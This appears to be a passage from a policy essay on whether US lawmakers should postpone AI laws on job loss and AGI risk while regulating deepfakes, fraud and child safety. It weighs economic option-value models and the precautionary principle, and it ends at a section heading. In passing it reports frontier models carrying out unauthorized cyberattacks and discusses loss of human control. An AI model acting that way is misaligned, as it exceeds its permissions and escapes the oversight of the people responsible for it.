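# Postponing laws on AI job loss and AGI risk while regulating urgent AI harms

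## What would be postponed, and the argument for postponing it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can address harms that AI systems already cause, such as fake sexual images of real people, or harms that many people expect from more capable systems, such as widespread job loss or a loss of human control over the technology. Some lawmakers, researchers and industry groups want legislatures to address the present harms first and postpone binding rules on jobs and very advanced AI. Opponents answer that it may be too late to act by then, or that legislatures can address both kinds of harm at once. The question is unsettled in the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. State legislatures took up 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

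### The harms, with a law or bill for each

Urgent harms are harms from AI systems already in use. They include deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video of real people doing things they never did), fraud with cloned voices, chatbots that endanger children, and automated decisions that discriminate. One law against such harms, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove such images on request.

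Job displacement is a reduction in jobs, hiring or hours because AI does work that people did. The definition includes hiring and hours because employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, but would not prevent them.

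Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Forecasters with stricter definitions of AGI will predict later dates, so "AGI is decades away" means little without a definition. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold for "advanced" as the technology changes, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Under the bill, the worst offenders could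 spend 20 years in prison.

AGI risk is large-scale harm from AGI or systems close to it, through loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. Laws on this risk can therefore cover models that aren't AGI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks from their frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue, so the California law can apply without an official deciding whether a model counts as AGI. So a proposal to "leave AGI for later" could mean declining to ban superintelligence, which many people who worry about AI would accept, or declining to require even a published safety plan.

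### Deferral, and three things that resemble it

Deferral means passing no binding rules on a subject for now while legislating on others. A Congress that passes nothing about AI is inactive, and it can't claim to have saved its time for more pressing problems.

Postponing these laws is compatible with studying the problems they would address, and most arguments for postponement depend on that study. If the reason to wait is that the evidence will improve, somebody has to gather it. Studying and regulating sometimes overlap. The Hawley–Warner bill, for example, would impose a binding duty on companies, but only to provide information.

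A ban on state laws is a much stronger measure than deferral by Congress alone, which leaves states such as California and New York free to act. If Congress bars the states from a subject (lawyers call this preemption) and writes no rule of its own, it imposes deferral on all fifty of them. A person can therefore consistently want Congress to wait on AGI risk and want California to go ahead. The Senate rejected one version of such a ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, when it struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then turned to executive action. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national policy, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy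 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By late November 2026 the administration had added a set of recommendations to Congress and a proposed agency statement, but it still had no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would divide the work the other way, leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and giving Congress the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his proposal from a panel in December. Under his plan, present harms would still get prompt attention, but from the states.

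### Who has put present harms first

The case for postponement took shape in 2023, mostly in reaction to an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published the letter that March, asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later DAIR (2023), an AI research institute, posted a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. Those harms, they said, included the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted immediate regulation requiring developers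 to disclose their training data and model architectures and making them accountable for what their products put out. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, calling it "a privilege that some of us don't have" to ignore active harms.

Later that spring, after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AGI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to concentrate on present problems, about which experts had been warning for years. Many AI scientists and executives then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. An essay in response, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), makes the timing argument most neatly. It argues that a global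 priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres immediately. They had not done so, and the essay expresses doubt that the threat was as pressing as a live pandemic or a war involving a nuclear power. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

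*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) is the most careful reply to that editorial. Price and Connelly both had connections to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were hardly neutral. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more important argument was that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain for this reason, since sending home one patient with a dangerous heart problem is so much worse than a wasted test. They used the accident rate in commercial aviation as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species. Aviation has about three serious accidents a year over some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million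 flights. Nobody had shown that the risk from AI was anywhere near that low.

This is a good argument against dismissing AGI risk, but a weaker one against postponing a law about it, because a law drafted today may do nothing to reduce even an intolerable risk. Price and Connelly acknowledged in 2023 that AGI was "not launching tomorrow". The AI researchers Brauner and Chan gave a different reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 magazine article, arguing that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. If they are right, a well-chosen law on present harms would also give some protection against later ones, and it would matter less which laws came first.

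The critics of 2023 are doubtful allies for people who now want to postpone job or AGI legislation, though they are sometimes cited as such. The DAIR statement treats AGI risk as a fantasy and a distraction, so it did not propose returning to the subject in a few years. Its position on labour was close to the opposite of deferral, since it named the treatment of workers among the first harms, though its concern was exploitation more than displacement. Calling every part of the danger "imagined" is also hard to defend now that frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as described in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

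A more bureaucratic version arrived in May 2024. Omaar and Castro (2024), in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, sorted 28 worries about AI by the response each deserved. The two work at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Their sorting came out like this:

- AI-specific regulation for 4 concerns, fraud and identity theft among them;
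- general regulation, which applies whether or not anyone used AI, for 6, including sexual deepfakes and the use of AI to build bioweapons;
- AI-specific policy short of regulation for 8, including superintelligence and cyberattacks;
- general policy short of regulation for 5, including the displacement of blue-collar and white-collar workers;
- no new policy for 5, including mass unemployment and unhealthy attachment to AI companions.

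Omaar and Castro expected AI to push people out of particular jobs, but not to cause mass unemployment. They wanted governments to respond to displacement with retraining, regional development, protection against income loss and help in finding new work. They argued that fear of mass unemployment rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that anything a machine does is lost to people. Productivity had grown for a century, yet American unemployment was near a record low. They set aside joblessness caused by AGI because AGI might take decades or never arrive. Part of their evidence on displacement was a 2022 report in which 89 percent of manufacturers said they used no AI. The report fairly described factories before ChatGPT, but it is of little use for judging office work now.

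On superintelligence, they called the existential risks hypothetical and "currently unprovable", and compared them to the chance of hostile extraterrestrials. They proposed an institute to work out how to test for AGI and what researchers should do if they found it. In effect, this would postpone legislation while the institute studied the problem. That position is more serious than the comparison with aliens suggests, but the proposal leaves open what a government would do if the institute reported that AGI had been found.

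The White House arrived at a similar ordering in March 2026 in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of nonbinding recommendations to Congress. Its longest specific recommendations concern children. The framework recommends that Congress require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, give parents controls over privacy, screen time and content, and require those services to include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also recommends that Congress strengthen existing law enforcement against AI-enabled impersonation scams that target vulnerable people such as the elderly.

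On jobs, the White House wants to use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programmes, and wants more federal study of how AI changes the tasks within jobs. It proposes no duty for employers. For frontier models, it recommends that national-security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, make plans to mitigate any security concerns and consult the developers, but it proposes no new obligation for developers. It also recommends that Congress create no new body to write AI rules and that states not regulate AI development at all. *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the last recommendation with the frontier laws that California and New York passed in 2025, and it is hard to see how either law could survive it intact.

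*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), infers that the administration, given its light-touch approach, would probably prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and then decline to regulate it itself. On AGI risk, the March recommendations therefore go beyond postponement. On job displacement, they are closer to ordinary postponement and include a research programme.

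These groups share an order of priorities but little else. The DAIR authors wanted to restrain the companies that build AI, while Omaar and Castro wanted to spare them needless rules that would "stifle innovation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) begins with winning the AI race, then turns to public unease about children and electricity bills. CSET raised the possibility that the White House put child safety first to make preemption more acceptable, though its analysts also allowed that the administration may simply have recognised a popular bipartisan cause. The groups' agreement is not strong evidence for these priorities, because they reached it by different reasoning and would disagree about the next step once Congress had dealt with deepfakes and scams.

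### The argument in five premises

None of these authors makes the whole argument, and some would reject parts of it. Its most defensible form needs five premises.

1. Urgent harms are known, and legislatures can regulate them now. Victims can testify, and the remedy is often an amendment to a law that already exists. In 2024, Omaar and Castro noted, 48 states had laws against distributing intimate images without consent, but only about a dozen had extended them to computer-generated images. The trouble is that the list of known harms keeps changing: the same authors saw too little evidence on AI companions to justify any policy, and 22 months later the White House wanted chatbot makers to design against self-harm.

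2. Legislative capacity is scarce. Committees have limited hours, few staff members understand the technology, and a long fight over superintelligence could sink a child-safety bill that had the votes. Price and Connelly's retort applies to legislatures too, since separate committees can work on separate bills, and whether one subject really crowds out another is something researchers can test by experiment.

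3. Knowledge of the later harms will improve. Economists call the gain from deciding later, with better information, the option value of waiting. Omaar and Castro relied on it when they discussed AI tools for designing biological molecules: without tests for dangerous capabilities, they argued, officials could not sensibly decide what a regulation should cover. But much of the missing information sits inside companies, which may keep it there until a law obliges them to share it.

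4. Enough time remains. The period that matters runs from today to the harm, and it has to be longer than the lead time of a law, which is the time from a bill's proposal until officials can enforce its duties. Twenty years to AGI would leave ample room for delay, while three might leave none. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", in objecting to a bill that would tie the states' hands for that long.

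5. Rules passed later will still work. A future Congress would need the same power over AI companies that the present one has, and the damage done in the meantime would have to be of a kind that a law can repair or at least stop. A government can pay benefits to a laid-off worker a year late, at some cost to the worker, but it may have no way to recover control of an AI system or to undo a catastrophic attack.

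Two of the premises, scarce capacity and improving knowledge, are reasons to wait, and either could be enough alone. The other two, remaining time and the effectiveness of later rules, must both hold, or waiting would be reckless. Waiting would fail if the harm arrived before the laws were passed, or if the laws were passed in time but couldn't work.

The answers can also differ by subject. Committee time is scarce whichever bill Congress postpones, but the other conditions depend on the bill. Labour economists learn about displacement from payrolls and job advertisements as it happens, whereas the most informative evidence about loss of control might not arrive until control is lost. Someone could consistently accept the argument for postponing a robot tax and reject it for frontier models, or the reverse. The 2023 essay on urgency runs into this difficulty because it covers whether the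 danger is pressing now, but a legislator also needs to know how long the remedy takes to build.

### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and lead 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Few of the winners talk about postponing laws on job loss or AGI risk. Sanders told NPR that people worry about AI taking their jobs, alongside its effects on their privacy and their children's mental health (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)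 predicts that the new majorities will press for bills on frontier-model safety, workers' welfare, data centres and civil rights, among other issues.

These laws would be hard to pass. Trump says regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, and he can veto what Congress sends him. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Even without a veto, a bill needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives that relies largely on internal and external auditors, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", as AP reported on 4 December. No federal statute yet imposes safety duties on the developers of frontier models. The House bill that comes closest, the FRONTIER Act, is still being redrafted,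 and AP found no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers also have not settled who would write it. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

Deferral could therefore happen without anyone in the majority choosing it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March recommendations. Bills that follow those recommendations are the ones a president could sign. If Congress stopped there, it would pass rules on children and fraud, fund some training and some research on jobs, and leave frontier developers without binding federal duties. Daniels added that Democrats may struggle to convince their constituents that such a package addresses all their concerns.

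## When waiting for better evidence pays

Congress could defend a package limited to protecting children and preventing fraud if waiting would lead to better rules on jobs and AGI risk. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for land use and pollution. In their models, uncertainty justifies waiting only if the decision maker expects to learn something useful in the meantime and acting now would incur costs that can't be fully recovered later.

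### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for wild land that nobody can restore after development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the simplest version. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or permanently develop it. The owner learns how much the wild land will be worth in the second period only just before the second decision, and can use that knowledge only if the land is still undeveloped.

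Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wild land will later be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and that developed land will be worth 40. An owner who had to fix the later use today would go by averages and choose preservation, for an expected 50. An owner who could decide later would preserve the land if it proved to be worth 100 and develop it if it proved to be worth 0, for an average of 70. The difference of 20 is the option value. In general:

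option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the average over the possible futures. The option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. It is zero if no new information would change the decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company deciding whether to build a factory this year or next doesn't know if the price of its product will rise or fall in the meantime. If it can't recover the cost of the factory, it may do better to wait, even if it expects a profit from building now, because it can then decide not to build if the price falls. Fisher showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. He also stressed that postponing a decision has no option value if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting.

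Whether option value favours passing an AI law or postponing it depends on which would be harder to undo, the law or the harm. People who want to defer AI laws usually treat the law as an expensive commitment that legislators may regret, like a factory built on wild land. But a law can also prevent lasting harm, as a ban on building keeps the land wild. Arrow and Fisher's result strengthened the case for restraining the developer, not the regulator.

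### Costs that nobody can recover

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. In the model, a government can end 300,000 tons of pollution a year by imposing a one-time cost of $2 billion. Each ton that remains in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether that figure has become $10 or $30, which are equally likely.

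An ordinary cost–benefit analysis favours the policy, by $0.5 billion. Yet the government does better, by $87 million, if it waits ten years and then acts only if the damage has turned out to be high. Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result:

- If the pollution dissipates at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, so that the damage lasts longer, immediate action is better by $162 million.
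- If the government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by repealing it, immediate action is better by $98 million.

Greater uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting in this model. When Pindyck widened the possible damage to $0 or $40 and kept the average at $20, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. He called this a "good news principle". A government that acts early regrets it only if the damage turns out to be low, and a wider range makes that regret larger. So uncertainty about AI's effects can be a reasonable argument for waiting, if it doesn't also raise the average harm.

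Possible catastrophes often raise the average. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) reviewed models of climate policy and found that those without catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly. Models with catastrophes could support earlier and stricter limits, but only if emissions strongly affected the chance of catastrophe. In a 1994 model by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe that arrives at the same rate however much people emit is a reason to emit more, because emitting less would not reduce the risk.

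The equivalent problem for AGI is a law that only moves dangerous work to another country, which would leave the risk about the same however terrible the outcome might be. Pindyck also observed that the climate studies more or less assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence. Much of the writing about AGI risk has the same weakness.

### A two-period test for a law

Consider a legislature that can pass a rule now or wait until one later date, by which time it will know whether the harm is real. Let:

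- p be the chance that the harm is real;
- c be the cost of the rule, which nobody can recover;
- H be the harm after the later date if nobody acts;
- a and a′ be the shares of H that an early rule and a late rule would prevent;
- D be the damage during the wait that an early rule would have prevented.

A legislature that acts now imposes the cost c whether or not the harm is real. If the harm is real, which has probability p, society also suffers (1−a)H, the part that the rule fails to prevent. The expected loss is therefore c + p(1−a)H.

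A legislature that waits imposes the cost only if the harm proves real, but society then suffers the damage done during the wait as well as whatever the late rule fails to prevent. The expected loss is p[c + (1−a′)H + D]. Subtracting one from the other shows that deferral is better when:

(1−p)c > p[(a−a′)H + D]

The left side is the expected benefit of avoiding a needless rule, and the right side is the expected harm from acting late. The examples below use invented numbers and are not estimates for any real law.

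| Illustration | Saving from waiting | Price of being late | Better choice | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p=0.2, c=10, H=100, a−a′=0.1, D=5 | 8 | 3 | Wait | 40% |
| The same, with H=1000 and a−a′=0.5 | 8 | 101 | Act | 2% |
| The first case, with c=1 | 0.8 | 3 | Act | 6% |

The rule in the top row may well be worth having. If the early rule prevents 70 percent of the harm and the late one 60 percent, the expected loss is 21 with no rule, 16 with the early rule and 11 with waiting. A legislator who compared the early rule only with having no rule would pass it and miss the better option of waiting.

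In the middle row, the harm is ten times as large and a late rule is much less effective than an early one. Waiting is a serious mistake in this case, even though the chance that the harm is real is still 20 percent. In the bottom row, the harm is modest and the rule imposes little burden, as a reporting duty might. Passing such a rule is better than waiting to find out whether it is necessary.

These results assume that waiting reveals the truth. Suppose it does so only with probability r, and the legislature passes the rule anyway if it learns nothing. The saving from waiting falls to r(1−p)c, while the expected loss from acting late stays the same. In the top row, waiting is better only if r is above 37.5 percent. If r is zero, the legislature passes the same rule later and society is worse off by 3. A legislator who proposes to wait for evidence on AGI risk should therefore be able to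 say what evidence is needed, who will collect it, and by when.

Being able to repeal a rule also weakens the case for waiting. If legislators can recover a share s of the cost by repealing a rule that proves unnecessary, waiting saves only (1−p)(1−s)c. In the top row, acting now becomes better once s passes 62.5 percent. Legislators can make repeal easier by giving the rule an expiry date.

The test doesn't account for legislators' disagreement about p, or for costs and harms that have no common unit. Evidence can also be misleading. Several years without incident may mean that a system is safe, or that it hasn't yet had the opportunity or the ability to do damage.

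### Slowing the technology instead of the law

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a different kind of waiting. The government always has the power to regulate, and it delays the use of the new technology.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a "disaster", such as mass unemployment, disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, since a more capable system can do more harm when people misuse it.

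Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the estimated chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, the estimate falls at the rate λμ(1−μ). Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial μ at 20 percent and the average wait at 20 years. They assumed that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's gross output.

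The best policy in the model is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years, but it takes almost 60 if the new one grows at 3.8 percent.

Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. It makes a disaster more damaging, and the extra growth makes later output more valuable relative to near-term output, so a short delay sacrifices little. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, however, Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster growth favours faster adoption.

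In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting in sectors where the risk is small for them but large for society. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If that is impractical, the government can impose a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. Some version of this policy is better than no regulation whenever companies bear less than the full damage.

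The model is poor support for deferring laws. Under it, the best course is to be cautious while the evidence comes in, and somebody has to impose that caution on companies that would rather move faster. The model also implies that we would learn very little from a short wait. On the same numbers, three years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20 percent to about 18 percent, and twenty years would lower it to about 8 percent.

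The 40 or 60 years are not a forecast, though. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent chance by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk to include lesser disasters. They acknowledged huge uncertainty about the right values, and noted that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

The economic model is also hard to apply to AGI risk because it counts damage only from sectors that have adopted the technology, whereas a stolen or uncontrolled frontier AI system might do harm before any industry used it. The model also treats damage as a sudden disaster, which doesn't describe job displacement well. Other economists model displacement as a gradual process.

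The assumption about learning is the most disputable. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985), a note on misreadings of Arrow and Fisher's work, pointed out that they had made the same assumption about land. If people discover harms only by using a technology, delaying its use also delays the discovery.

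Gans (2024) modeled that alternative in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 4, and benefits in the second period are worth 90 percent as much as benefits in the first. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3×4, or −0.2, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that it isn't, in which case society gains another 1 in the second period. The total expected value is −0.2 + 0.9×0.7×1, or 0.43, so adoption is worthwhile even though society expects to lose in the first period.

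The result holds only if society can stop using AI after bad news. If adoption is permanent, the best choice with these numbers is not to adopt AI at all. In other cases, Gans found that a limited first use could be best because society would learn from it.

Gans's assumption suits job displacement better than AGI risk. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model does an accountant's tasks, but they have to observe what employers do to learn how many accountants they stop hiring. Gans put job effects among the harms with recent precedents and associated catastrophic concerns mainly with AGI.

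Learning about loss of control from experience could be much more harmful, although the unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models were a warning and fell well short of catastrophe.

Governments can collect some of this evidence before a product reaches the public. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) proposed that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must go through limited trials, such as beta testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). After the trials, the regulator would approve or withdraw the system. In their model, taxes alone fail, partly because the regulator can't observe how risky developers believe their systems are. However, the regulator needs legal authority to require the trials, and a legislature has to grant it before anyone knows the results.

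### The price of an early rule

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) accept in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that AI's risks are real, but think legislators are much more likely to act too soon than too late. Their main reason is that statutes are "sticky", meaning that even a badly designed law can survive through inertia. Companies reorganise their products around a new law and hire staff to comply with it, and the people who benefit from the arrangement then defend it.

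A mistake in one large state can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture became, in effect, a national standard, and people understood only later that the flame retardants used to meet it harmed health. If a government requires safety audits but employs no one able to evaluate them, companies pay for audits that do little to protect the public. Dickinson and Frazier compare such audits with federal environmental impact statements, which may cost from $250,000 to $2 million each. The Government Accountability Office found little information on the benefits of those statements.

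Some mistakes have done far more harm than that. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because it kept a cleaner source of energy from competing. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. In the two-period test, c can include lives as well as money spent on compliance. An AI law that delayed a useful medicine would do this kind of harm, and its victims would be much harder to identify than those of a deepfake.

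Thresholds based on computing power are the standard AI example. They are convenient because developers can measure training computation before release, but the number in the statute stays fixed while computing becomes cheaper. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models may soon cover many ordinary ones. It can also fail to cover a dangerous model if developers find ways to build one with less computation.

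Dickinson and Frazier support this argument with two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. They claim that many more models than intended had passed the threshold or soon would, but they don't give a number. The drafting problem they identify is real, but neither bill had yet burdened anyone, because California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 a year before they wrote and the RAISE Act had not become law.

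A fairly simple remedy could be a statute that lets an agency change the number, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. The agency would then need staff who understand the technology well enough to choose a better one.

A stronger argument for delay is that legislators may learn how to write a better rule. The illustrations above assume that an early rule prevents more harm than a late one. Suppose instead that experience lets a late rule prevent 10 percentage points more of the harm. With H at 1,000, p at 0.2 and D at 5, the expected loss from being late becomes 0.2×(−100+5), or −19. Waiting is then better however small the burden of the early rule, and a larger harm strengthens the case for waiting.

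This is the best theoretical case for patience about AGI risk, and it deserves more attention than general complaints about innovation. It has two weaknesses. First, it holds only if the legislature can still act once it has learned enough, and companies can entrench themselves in the meantime. Second, it holds only if an early rule would prevent a better one later. If legislators can pass a modest rule now and amend it as they learn, they get both the early protection and the later improvement. The argument therefore depends on how hard the law is to change. Dickinson and Frazier support their claim that it is hard with examples, not with a count of how often legislatures correct such laws.

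Dickinson and Frazier would rely first on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Courts already decide who is responsible when a machine injures someone, and litigation brings out facts that legislators could not have anticipated. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives this position some theoretical support, because in many of its scenarios holding companies liable after the fact works better than restricting them in advance.

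Waiting for better evidence seems right for harms that courts can assess and companies can pay for. Lawsuits offer little to people who lose work to AI, because American employers are generally free to replace workers with machines. They are also weak protection against AGI risk, because a company can't pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds its assets, and a court can't hear the case until after the injury.

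### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared, or mitigation may have become impossible, especially after a sudden jump in capabilities. One response the report described was to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which moves some of the burden of proof from the government to the company.

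Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took the argument further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2025. They argued that evidence doesn't accumulate neutrally, because researchers find it easier to document harms that are simple to measure, and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. A demand for conclusive proof can therefore reward a company for not investigating harms. The tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research into dangers that its own scientists already knew about. Casper and his co-authors concluded that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for doing so, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

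A group of academics reached similar conclusions in a June 2025 report on frontier AI policy for California. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for their advice after vetoing SB 1047. The report also drew on the history of tobacco, and it recommended transparency, independent assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It advised legislators to keep any threshold easy to update, which partly addresses the complaint about computing power.

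This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to postpone every binding rule to learn more. In the two-period test, a disclosure law has a small c, so waiting to pass it saves little. It also raises r, the chance that waiting will settle anything, which makes it safer to postpone rules with a larger c. Anyone who believes strongly in the option value of waiting ought to want a disclosure law first. The Hawley–Warner reporting bill is roughly this kind of law for job displacement.

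Critics can fairly reply that disclosure costs money and that companies may publish long documents that reveal very little. Dickinson and Frazier's objection to unread audits also applies, because the government needs experts before it can learn much from what companies send it.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build that expertise now but hold off on heavy regulation. They argue that recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to test models take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. They would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation because they think even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the expense. They assume, without trying to prove it, that transformative AI is possible within ten years. They also describe the burden on companies as negligible, which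 companies may dispute.

Their position is still much stricter than the White House's March recommendations, under which agencies would rely largely on what developers chose to tell them.

A regulator may be able to write a sensible rule even when it knows little about how developers learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the rule with the best guaranteed result under any learning process a developer might face. They found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation could provide that guarantee. A real legislature could still set the tax or the limit badly, but the result undermines the claim that officials must understand a technology's future before they can regulate it.

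### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which lawyers developed mainly for the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They concede that scientists disagree about how large that risk is and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. A court might well reject the obligation they propose.

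The principle also has versions that would lead to very different laws. Winter and Bullock describe a strict version that forbids anything that might endanger the public unless someone first proves it safe. No one can prove that a revolutionary technology is safe, so this version would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, regardless of the benefits people would lose. The European Union uses a milder version, close to the two-period test, that compares the consequences of regulating with those of not regulating.

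Some scholars defend a strict rule only for the risk of extinction, arguing that if extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it may risk an infinite loss too. They add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger at all if authoritarian states kept developing the technology.

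The two-period test shows another gap in the argument from extinction. The test multiplies the harm, H, by a−a′, the extra share that an early rule would prevent. If a rule wouldn't reduce the risk, the size of H doesn't matter, so Price and Connelly's comparison with emergency medicine can't by itself justify a particular law.

When a law would reduce the risk, irreversibility makes the case for acting early much stronger, and the principle usefully counters demands for proof. It is much less useful for job displacement. Losing a career can do lasting damage, but a duty that Druzin and his colleagues derive from the right to life would not easily extend to layoffs. A government that wanted to act early on jobs would have to justify its rule with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that included the harm from delay.

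## Whether present and later harms compete for lawmakers' attention

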